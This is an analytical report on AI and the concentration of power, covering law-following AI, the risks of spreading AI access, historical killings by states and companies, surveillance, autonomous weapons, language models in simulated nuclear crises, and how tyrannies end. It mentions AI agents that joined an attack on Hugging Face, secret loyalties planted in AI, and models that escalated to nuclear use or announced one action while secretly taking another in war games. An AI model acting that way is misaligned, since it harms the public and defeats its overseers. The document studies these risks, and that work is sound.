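If machines replace soldiers and officials, designers could try to build the human ability to refuse orders into the machines. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that AI agents able to do computer work as well as human experts could also commit crimes with computers. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises their proposal that designers should make agents reject illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. The proposal is modelled on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. For example, an accountant who falsifies the books on a client's instructions is still responsible for the fraud. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, apply the idea to the state, and argue that before giving agents government power, officials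 should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed otherwise.

Nobody can yet build agents that refuse reliably enough for an army to use. In the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, but hundreds of others joined in. However, OpenAI had removed safeguards that its products have.

The law would also leave gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not prevent harms that arise only when AI acts at superhuman speed or scale, and that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. According to Forethought, inserting a secret loyalty may not be a crime, so developers would need separate rules against it. An elected leader can also take control gradually by changing the law, and Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example. In a dictatorship, an agent that obeyed the law would be obeying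 the dictator. Law-following AI would therefore protect people best against a sudden, plainly illegal coup in a country whose laws already limited its rulers.

Someone also has to decide what the law means, and Forethought finds a danger in every option. If AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, the writers gain hidden power. If it defers completely to a court, the judges could stage a coup, because perfectly deferential robots would obey a supreme court that claimed to be the government, while human soldiers would probably ignore it. If AI relies on the text alone, a plotter can look for loopholes. Davidson suggests that the AI could predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith, though he and Filan agreed that "good faith" is vague.

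Too much obedience to the law could also be harmful. Filan pointed out in the AXRP interview that the United States exists because its founders broke British law. Davidson conceded that even a carefully written rule might lock in too much. If California tried to secede illegally but with wide support across the country, the outcome today would depend partly on what soldiers and officials chose to do. In an automated army, the robots' training would already have determined which side they took, even if nobody had thought about the question.

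### What dispersal could cost

Spreading powerful AI widely would make coups harder, but it could make mass murder easier. Amodei argues that few people have both the skill and the desire to start a plague. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it never managed to use a contagious disease. A sufficiently capable model could give expert guidance to someone who has only the desire. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Amodei accepts that most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work, but he does not want to rely on that, because a single determined attacker could kill millions.

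Forethought replies that there are options between giving one holder access to a dangerous system and giving everyone access. Legislators, auditors and several agencies could all have access without the system becoming public. This answers much of the objection, though each extra holder gives thieves another target. If each holder independently had a 1 percent chance per year of having its copy stolen, ten holders would have nearly a 10 percent chance per year of at least one theft. They could reduce this risk by keeping the model in one place and using it through a shared, monitored service. But whoever ran the service could then cut off the others just before attempting a coup.

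Dispersing control could also intensify the race between developers. Forethought grants that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect its models better. Davidson's system of mutual checks needs only two companies, but those two could still face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to slow down. Preserving the checks while preventing a race would require a rule or an enforceable agreement that slowed both companies, like the legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026.

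Rivalry between countries is harder to limit. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and give democracies the AI they need to stay ahead of it. Yet Forethought expects armies to deploy obedient robots without proper safeguards, partly out of fear of a rival. Amodei recognises the tension and compares well-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

A company that trains its AI to refuse certain orders also gains power over public decisions. Its unelected employees would be deciding what an elected government could do. That complaint is central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A refusal based on public law is easier to defend than one based on the company's own ethics, because legislators can change the law and courts can interpret it. Companies could also publish the documents that set out how their models should behave, as Forethought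 recommends, so that outsiders could see what the models would refuse.

Legislators could go further and require all military AI, whoever supplies it, to refuse unlawful orders. Elected representatives would then set the limit, and a president acting alone could not lawfully remove it. But a president whose party controlled the legislature might get the law repealed, and the company's own refusal could then be one of the few obstacles left.

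## What the record of states and private actors shows

People who fear governments more than companies often cite the twentieth century, when governments killed tens of millions of unarmed people and built nuclear weapons, the only weapons that could destroy a civilisation within hours. But historians dispute the best-known death tolls. Governments also held nearly all the means of killing on that scale, so it is hard to tell whether companies would have behaved better with the same means.

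### Rummel's estimates

The American political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *20th Century Democide* that governments murdered almost 170 million people from 1900 to 1987, more than four times the about 38.5 million who died in battle over the same period. He thought the true number of murders could conceivably be near 360 million.

Rummel calls these killings democide, meaning the intentional killing of unarmed people by a government. The term includes genocide, executions without trial, deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines. It also includes the indiscriminate bombing of cities, so Britain and the United States are on his list. To build the total, he collected more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes or groups. He worked out a low and a high figure for each, chose a figure in between, and added up the chosen figures.

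This method gives weak sources a lot of influence. If a careful historian puts the deaths in a massacre at 100,000 and an exiles' newspaper puts them at 900,000, the midpoint is 500,000, even when the historian is right. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), Dulić found this kind of error in Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia, which relied largely on hearsay and highly biased writers. Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel out, but Dulić showed that they do not when the high estimates are far above the low ones. Rummel objected, and in *A Reply to Rummel* (2004) Dulić answered that Rummel had avoided the central question, the quality of his sources.

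Rummel's Soviet figures have held up less well. He estimated that the labour camps probably killed almost 40 million people in about 70 years. *Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?*, which the historian Timothy Snyder wrote for The New York Review of Books after the Soviet archives opened, puts deaths in the camps under Stalin at two to three million. Snyder estimates that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. For Nazi Germany, he estimates about 11 million deliberate killings, or more than 12 million including foreseeable deaths, compared with Rummel's 21 million.

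Estimates of the death toll depend on definitions as much as on sources. In a later note to *20th Century Democide*, Rummel raised his total for the century to 262 million. He added 50 million deaths in European colonies, and changed his figure for the famine under Mao from zero to 38 million because he had come to see it as intentional. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff criticised him for almost always preferring the highest guesses and for using such a broad concept. She also defended him, arguing that few killers keep accurate records and that nobody can compile precise figures for the whole world.

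The general claim still holds after these corrections. Snyder's higher figures for Hitler and Stalin, plus the 30 million or more people he says starved under Mao, total at least 51 million deaths. Without the Chinese famine, the total is still 21 million. Most battle deaths also occurred in wars that governments fought.

However, governments differed enormously in how many people they killed. Rummel attributes only about 1 percent of democide to democracies, mostly killings of foreigners in wartime that officials hid from their own voters. He concluded that people should limit and check power. Harff considers this too simple, arguing that unchecked power permits mass murder but is not its root cause. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, but its executions number only in the hundreds, while democratic Sri Lanka killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected rebels and supporters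 in 1989 and 1990. The record is a stronger reason to fear any government that courts and voters cannot restrain than to fear a democracy where they still can.

The record also contains no permanent tyranny. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany, a Vietnamese invasion removed the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, and less murderous rulers took over in the Soviet Union and China after Stalin and Mao died. AI might weaken some limits on tyranny, including foreign armies and rulers' mortality, so these regimes show what rulers may attempt but little about how long an AI-assisted regime would last.

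### Who does the killing now

Recent figures are less one-sided. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts about 244,600 deaths in organised violence in 2025. About 76,500 of the dead were civilians whom armed groups or governments killed deliberately, the most since 1994. The main cause was a series of massacres by a paramilitary force, the Sudan Founding Alliance, after it captured the city of El Fasher. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) attributes almost 5,900 of the 76,500 deaths, or about 8 percent, to governments. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today*, which uses a separate count, attributes 59 percent of civilian deaths that year to non-state armed groups and mobs.

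This does not suggest that companies are more dangerous, because a force that captures cities is closer to a government than to a software firm. Rummel counted rebels and warlords who controlled territory as de facto governments. Conflicts with a state on at least one side also accounted for about 153,000 of the year's deaths, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

### Nuclear weapons

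Only states have ever owned nuclear weapons, although private contractors build missiles and help run weapons laboratories. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The two bombs the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, but false alarms have created a risk of mistaken launch.

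On 9 November 1979, computer screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighter planes and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president. Officers then checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. It took them about six minutes to decide that the alarm was false. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system.

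The Soviet Union had a similar scare shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were tense. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that an American missile was on its way, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

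Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and the commanders above him might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close this came to war. But in both cases the machines were wrong, and people had a few minutes and independent data to check them. An AI system that responded automatically would remove that chance.

Governments have also become more secretive about their nuclear arsenals. Britain and France no longer publish the size of theirs. The last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Matt Korda, a researcher at SIPRI, warns that leaders in increasingly authoritarian nuclear states may not receive accurate information in a crisis.

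### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, and three years later it joined the Soviet Union and others in signing a treaty banning them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union was then starting a massive expansion of its own programme. It became the largest in history and continued in Russia at least into the 1990s. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's standard history, puts its workforce at 65,000, spread across civilian research centres, ministries and agencies.

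American intelligence had spread false stories that the United States was still making biological weapons, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue that Soviet officials increased anthrax production because they believed the stories, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

The programme's best-documented accident happened in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people. Workers at Compound 19, a military plant, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours, and the wind carried anthrax spores over the south of the city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

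Independent scientists could not investigate at the site until 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed what happened from pathologists' notes, gravestones, interviews and a list the government had used to compensate families. They mapped where 66 patients had spent their days during the week of the release. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running downwind from Compound 19. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes in the strip that week. The wind blew along the strip on Monday 2 April but rarely did so during the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle also died in villages up to 50 kilometres away along the same line.

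The team confirmed 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The compensation list had 68 names, but the evidence did not support an anthrax diagnosis for three of them, and the team added one unidentified man. The true toll may be higher. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put it at about 105 and an article that gave a figure as high as a thousand.

The accident stayed local because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. The same mistake with a contagious disease could have been far worse. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) report in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* that Soviet researchers also engineered a vaccine strain of anthrax to resist several antibiotics, though the strain that escaped showed no sign of engineering. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events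 from 1975-2016*, state weapons programmes have almost certainly had several other accidents since the treaty took effect. Secrecy therefore makes the state's record look better than it is. Hugging Face announced its 2026 break-in within days, whereas independent scientists took 15 years to publish a full account of Sverdlovsk.

### What private actors have done

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, tried harder than any other private group to acquire weapons of mass destruction. It had chemists, its own factory and hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1993 its members sprayed liquid anthrax from a roof in Tokyo, but they had used a vaccine strain that does not cause the disease, and nobody fell ill. Attempts with botulinum toxin also failed, but the sect's attack with sarin, a nerve gas, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, five members punctured bags of impure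 sarin with sharpened umbrellas on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands.

In 2001, someone in the United States posted anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, and that he acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel that reviewed the case in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, this was a private crime that depended on skills and materials from a government programme, so it is partly evidence about private actors and partly evidence about states.

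The deadliest chemical accident happened at a company's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped on the night of 2 December 1984 after water entered a storage tank. Union Carbide, an American firm, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. The tank's refrigeration was off, and other safety equipment was out of service or too small for a leak of that size. Union Carbide blamed sabotage. The first official count was 2,259 deaths, and some estimates of the eventual toll exceed 15,000. The company paid $470 million to settle the claims. Under the externality argument, a firm that expects to pay so little for so many deaths will take too little care. But state industry has had disasters just as bad. At least 26,000 people died when the Banqiao Dam and others nearby failed in China in 1975.

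| | Who was responsible | Deaths | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings by governments, 1900–87 | 219 regimes or groups in Rummel's data; a few did most of it | Almost 170 million according to Rummel, probably far fewer; at least 51 million on Snyder's figures for three regimes | Mostly deliberate, with dispute over famines |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states now; one has used them in war | Roughly 110,000 to 210,000 in 1945 | Deliberate in 1945; accidental launch is a continuing risk |
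| Soviet biological weapons | One state with 65,000 staff | At least 66 at Sverdlovsk | Accident in a deliberate weapons programme |
| Aum Shinrikyo | One sect | 22 in the two sarin attacks, none from anthrax | Deliberate |
| Anthrax letters | One government scientist, according to the FBI | 5 | Deliberate |
| Bhopal | One company | From 2,259 to more than 15,000 | Accident, or sabotage according to the company |

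The table leaves out a much larger private harm, the African slave trade, which Rummel estimates killed nearly 17 million people over about 400 years. Merchants carried out much of that trade, often with charters and protection from their governments.

Private companies have also used armies to conquer territory. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands to control the supply of nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the islands' roughly 15,000 people. The English East India Company later had some 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. Both companies held powers granted by a state, so they are imperfect examples of private actors. Their history still suggests that companies killed less than governments in the twentieth century partly because they no longer had armies. That fits Forethought's concern about concentrated power better than a concern about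 governments alone.

### Does the record carry over to AI?

States still have much of what made them dangerous, including their armies, their secrecy and their fear of falling behind rivals. The Soviet anthrax programme shows how a false belief about an enemy can drive an arms race, and a government today would find it hard to know what a rival's secret AI project could do. The Soviet Union also hid weapons work inside civilian institutions. Military AI work would be easy to hide in the same way, because one data centre can serve both a hospital and an army.

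The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and one of its leading signatories broke it on an enormous scale. Miotti's proposed treaty banning superintelligence could fail in the same way if it relied on governments' promises.

But AI differs from older weapons in who builds it. Governments ran the first nuclear programmes and controlled the uranium and plutonium, so private groups never had a realistic chance of building a bomb. Companies lead frontier AI, and governments often have to buy or borrow what those companies make. A company might therefore be the first to hold a decisive capability, and how governments behaved in the past may be a poor guide to how it would behave.

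Copying could increase the number of actors even more. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, and a second bomb needs more uranium, but a second copy of a model costs almost nothing. Aum had money and determination but lacked skill in biology. The sender of the anthrax letters, if he was Ivins, had that skill through his work for the army. Amodei fears that a model could supply it to anyone who asked. Attackers would still need equipment and materials, so Aum's failure remains some evidence that such attacks are hard, though weaker than it was in 1993.

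Misaligned AI has no precedent. In every case in the table, people either chose to kill or made a mistake with a substance that, unlike an AI, could not plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a closer parallel, but they hurt nobody. No system capable of causing a catastrophe by itself has yet existed, so the absence of deaths from misalignment is not evidence of safety.

The record of states and private actors deserves the most weight when the danger is a ruler using AI to do what rulers have done before, such as hunting down opponents. It deserves much less weight when the danger is a small group using a model to help make a pathogen, and almost none when the danger is an AI system that escapes everyone's control.

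### Survivorship bias

Judging existential risk from history also invites survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted long enough to be seen. People can look back only on histories that somebody survived.

Suppose that 1,000 planets like Earth built nuclear weapons 80 years ago, and that each has since had a 1 percent chance per year of a war that kills everyone. About 450 of them would still have inhabitants. Historians on all of those planets would find no nuclear extinction in their records. The record would almost always be the same on planets where the risk was a hundred times smaller, so people cannot tell from a clean record alone which kind of planet they live on.

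Philosophers disagree about whether survival should count as evidence. Someone who starts out thinking the two levels of risk equally likely could reason that survival is more probable on the safer planets, and so raise the chance of living on one from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Others object that if we had not survived, nobody would be here to observe it, so the chance should stay at 50 percent. Even on the first view, 80 years of survival is only mildly reassuring.

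The bias is much smaller for disasters that leave many witnesses. If a nuclear war had killed a tenth of humanity in 1970, billions of people would remember it, so the absence of such a war is evidence that they are not very frequent. False alarms are also useful evidence because survivors can count and study them, at least when governments release the records.

Only states have held weapons that might kill nearly everyone, so survivorship bias mainly hides risks that states created, and the nuclear record could make governments look safer than they were. Companies have no comparable record, and nobody has yet seen what a company would do with an AI system as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal.

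## What governments already do with AI

Governments already use AI to watch their own people and to find targets in war, and their armed forces are testing it for planning. These uses fall far short of an existential catastrophe, but they show which parts of the two main routes to one already have some basis in practice. Those routes are a war between great powers and a tyranny that nobody can remove.

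### Surveillance in China

Some of the best evidence that AI helps a government control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. The paper combines news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (such as threats to boycott) from 2014 to 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. It compares prefectures (administrative areas usually centred on a city) in each quarter of the year.

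When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, and a badly handled flood can bring them onto the streets, but neither otherwise gives the police an obvious reason to buy facial recognition. Unrest that the weather helped cause led to an even larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Adjusting for local income and government revenue, which bad weather might also affect, made little difference.

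It is harder to establish whether the technology works, because the police buy most of it where unrest is most common. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by comparing how different prefectures responded to weather that favours protest. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police's stock of facial recognition was one standard deviation larger. Combining the software with high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect by more than half, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference.

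The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly no effect to a half. Police forces that bought more AI may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The data come from news reports, which Chinese censors can influence, but the researchers found similar counts in other sources and argue that censors mostly leave reports of local unrest alone.

Even if the estimate is right, the technology reduced unrest without ending it. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions the next month. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

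The study also found that political control helped the AI industry. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost 50 percent. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Government purchases of surveillance tools can therefore help private firms develop better tools to sell to that government and to others.

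### Surveillance in democracies

Police in democracies use much of the same technology, mostly to find suspects. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces with live facial recognition and made 962 arrests after matches. The force published these figures and counted ten false alerts. In 2025, immigration officers in the United States began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from a photograph of their face.

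In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban the Budapest Pride march and to use facial recognition to identify people who attended, so that the police could fine them. It passed even though the European Union's restrictions on live facial recognition had taken effect a month earlier. A very large crowd marched anyway in June, and the police later said they would not fine the participants.

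The Hungarian case shows that an elected government can turn a policing tool against a peaceful assembly, and that a threat of identification may fail when too many people ignore it. This kind of defiance would be harder if a government could fine every marcher automatically, without police officers or courts processing the cases.

### Weapons that choose their targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

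Weapons used in current wars are often only partly autonomous. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can complete an attack on their own after a pilot has picked the target, because jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone approaches. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* cites a Reuters report that weapons with autonomous functions have also raised concerns in Sudan and the Middle East. In 2021, United Nations investigators reported that one side in Libya had used Turkish-made drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator. They did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating this way. Anews notes that public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

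Human approval of a strike can also be a formality. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target before authorising an attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the magazine's account is accurate, a rule that a human must approve every strike would have changed little.

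A US Defense Department directive, updated in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves commanders to judge what level is appropriate, so it permits a weapon that picks its own targets. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the department can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

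Countries have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and ended without agreeing to negotiate one.

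The convention's members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents, and says that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

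Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest.

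The result supports the claim by both Tabarrok and Buterin that governments resist limits on their own military AI, but the claim applies to some governments much more than others. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian-language report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

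Today's autonomous weapons are far from an existential threat. They take away a soldier's chance to refuse to fire, but they still depend on crews to maintain, arm and launch them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Armed forces are also exploring AI that gives advice. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US Defense Department was testing five large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on military planning in a simulated conflict. Researchers have since studied what such models would recommend in a conflict that could turn nuclear.

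*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which AI agents led eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day an agent could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, using the same model for all eight countries in each game. They played each of three scenarios ten times with each model. One scenario began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack, and the third with no conflict.

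| Model | Nuclear strikes as a share of all actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None |
| Claude 2.0 | None |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 to 0.21 percent, depending on the scenario |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.14 to 0.20 percent |
| GPT-4 without safety training | About 7 percent |

All five models tended to build up their armed forces, even when they could have disarmed and gained benefits such as political stability. Some runs also escalated suddenly, with no predictable pattern. These models are now obsolete, but the effect of training may be a more lasting finding, since the version of GPT-4 without it regularly launched nuclear weapons and the ordinary version never did.

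In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer models and a much harsher game. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

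In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons intended for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack or went further. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a rule that simulated accidents turned its choice into all-out war.

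No model surrendered or made even a minimal concession, although the game offered eight ways to do so. Nuclear threats and strikes were also poor deterrents, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its games against the other models. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. The games with deadlines also used different crisis stories, which may explain part of the change.

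Models with safety training almost never used nuclear weapons in the first experiment and almost always did in the second, which is a reason for caution. Newer models may be more aggressive, but the design of the games probably matters more. The first game gave eight countries a wide choice of peaceful actions. The second began with two nuclear rivals in a crisis and rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that took the more aggressive action. A player could win by getting far enough ahead, and the game did not count civilian deaths.

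Payne had no human players for comparison, so the high rate of nuclear use might be due as much to the game's rules as to AI. But he cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national-security experts in the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

Real nuclear command also works very differently. A president would hear from several advisers, check a warning against independent sensors and know that the consequences were real. Payne acknowledges that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few for reliable statistics. His results are better evidence about the advice a model might give. A tired official with only minutes to decide might follow that advice without much thought, a risk that also worried Rivera and colleagues.

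### What nuclear powers have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not mention the information that reaches the person who decides. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 both began with bad information, and an AI system could cause another false alarm even if it had no power to launch weapons.

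Russia did not join either statement. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Once activated, the system could detect signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command, and then pass the power to launch to a small crew in a bunker. The Soviet designers kept people in the system, but a government that fears losing its leaders in the first few minutes of an attack might automate more of its response so that it can retaliate without them.

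None of these promises includes inspections. Governments keep the details of nuclear command secret, so a rival would struggle to check whether an AI system had become part of it.

### From present uses to catastrophe

Getting from any of these uses to an existential catastrophe would take several more steps, and the evidence becomes much thinner along the way.

| Route | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
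| War | Armed forces use AI to find targets and test it for planning | Well documented |
| War | People approve what the AI recommends with little checking | Reported in Gaza, but the Israeli army disputes the account |
| War | A faulty warning or bad advice from AI starts a nuclear war | Conjecture; earlier false alarms did not involve modern AI, and people caught them |
| War | The war kills nearly everyone or prevents recovery | Conjecture; even very high estimates of deaths leave billions of survivors |
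| Tyranny | Police use AI to reduce protest | Supported by the Chinese data, though the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Tyranny | A ruler no longer needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate | Conjecture; today's systems still need people |
| Tyranny | The regime outlasts its founders without loosening its control | A few regimes have managed this for decades, none permanently |
| Tyranny | No outside power can or will remove it | True of some countries now, but conjecture for the whole world |

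A war could also begin deliberately. Suppose AI helped one country find nearly all of its rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers. The first country's leaders might think they could destroy those weapons in a surprise attack and survive retaliation from the rest. The rival might fear this and attack first, or put its own missiles under automatic control. That fear could be dangerous even if the tracking system did not work. No government has publicly demonstrated such a system, so this remains a theory.

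It is also uncertain how many people would survive a nuclear war. Climate modellers led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than 5 billion people. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but about 3 billion people would survive and might rebuild.

The largest gap on the route to tyranny is between AI that helps the police and AI that replaces them. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards needing fewer people, but a ruler still depends on those desk officers and on the soldiers who back up the police.

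### Why past tyrannies ended

A regime that no longer needed its people would still need a way to stay in power. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines what has so far kept governments that try to control every part of life, such as those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, from lasting. He argues that only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to keep power, and that most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A tyranny designed to last might therefore kill far fewer people than those regimes did.

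Foreign armies ended Nazi rule, but Caplan thinks succession mattered more in the Soviet Union and China. In his view, the leaders who relaxed control after Stalin and Mao had lost some of their faith, partly because they could see that people in freer countries lived better.

A post on Econlib (2005) describes a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. If they let future leaders learn about the outside world, those leaders may stop believing in the system, but if they shut it out, their country falls dangerously behind its rivals. Either choice threatens the regime in the long run, as long as free countries exist.

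Technology could help with the first half of the dilemma. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists better surveillance among the developments that Caplan thought could make such regimes more stable, since it might expose disillusioned officials before they reached the top. Medicine that greatly extended a dictator's life would postpone the succession. AI could go further if a ruler could train systems to keep enforcing his policies after his death, since those systems, unlike Stalin's successors, would not envy life abroad. But nobody has shown that they would keep following his aims for centuries, and a misaligned system might pursue something else.

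AI might also weaken the second half. A closed country falls behind because it cuts itself off from foreign ideas, and AI that did its own research could replace some of those ideas. The Chinese evidence shows political control and innovation supporting each other, but it does not show that an isolated tyranny could keep up, because China is not closed in Caplan's sense. Its AI companies sell abroad, read foreign research and have relied on foreign chips.

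North Korea is a difficult case for the theory. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice without loosening its control much, although South Korea is far richer. Family succession, nuclear weapons and Chinese support seem to have been enough to keep the family in power without advanced AI. Yet the regime controls only about 26 million people and poses no threat of ruling everyone else.

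A tyranny would need much wider reach to become an existential catastrophe. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* says that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. It describes several of the necessary steps as unlikely. Econlib (2008) gives Caplan's estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

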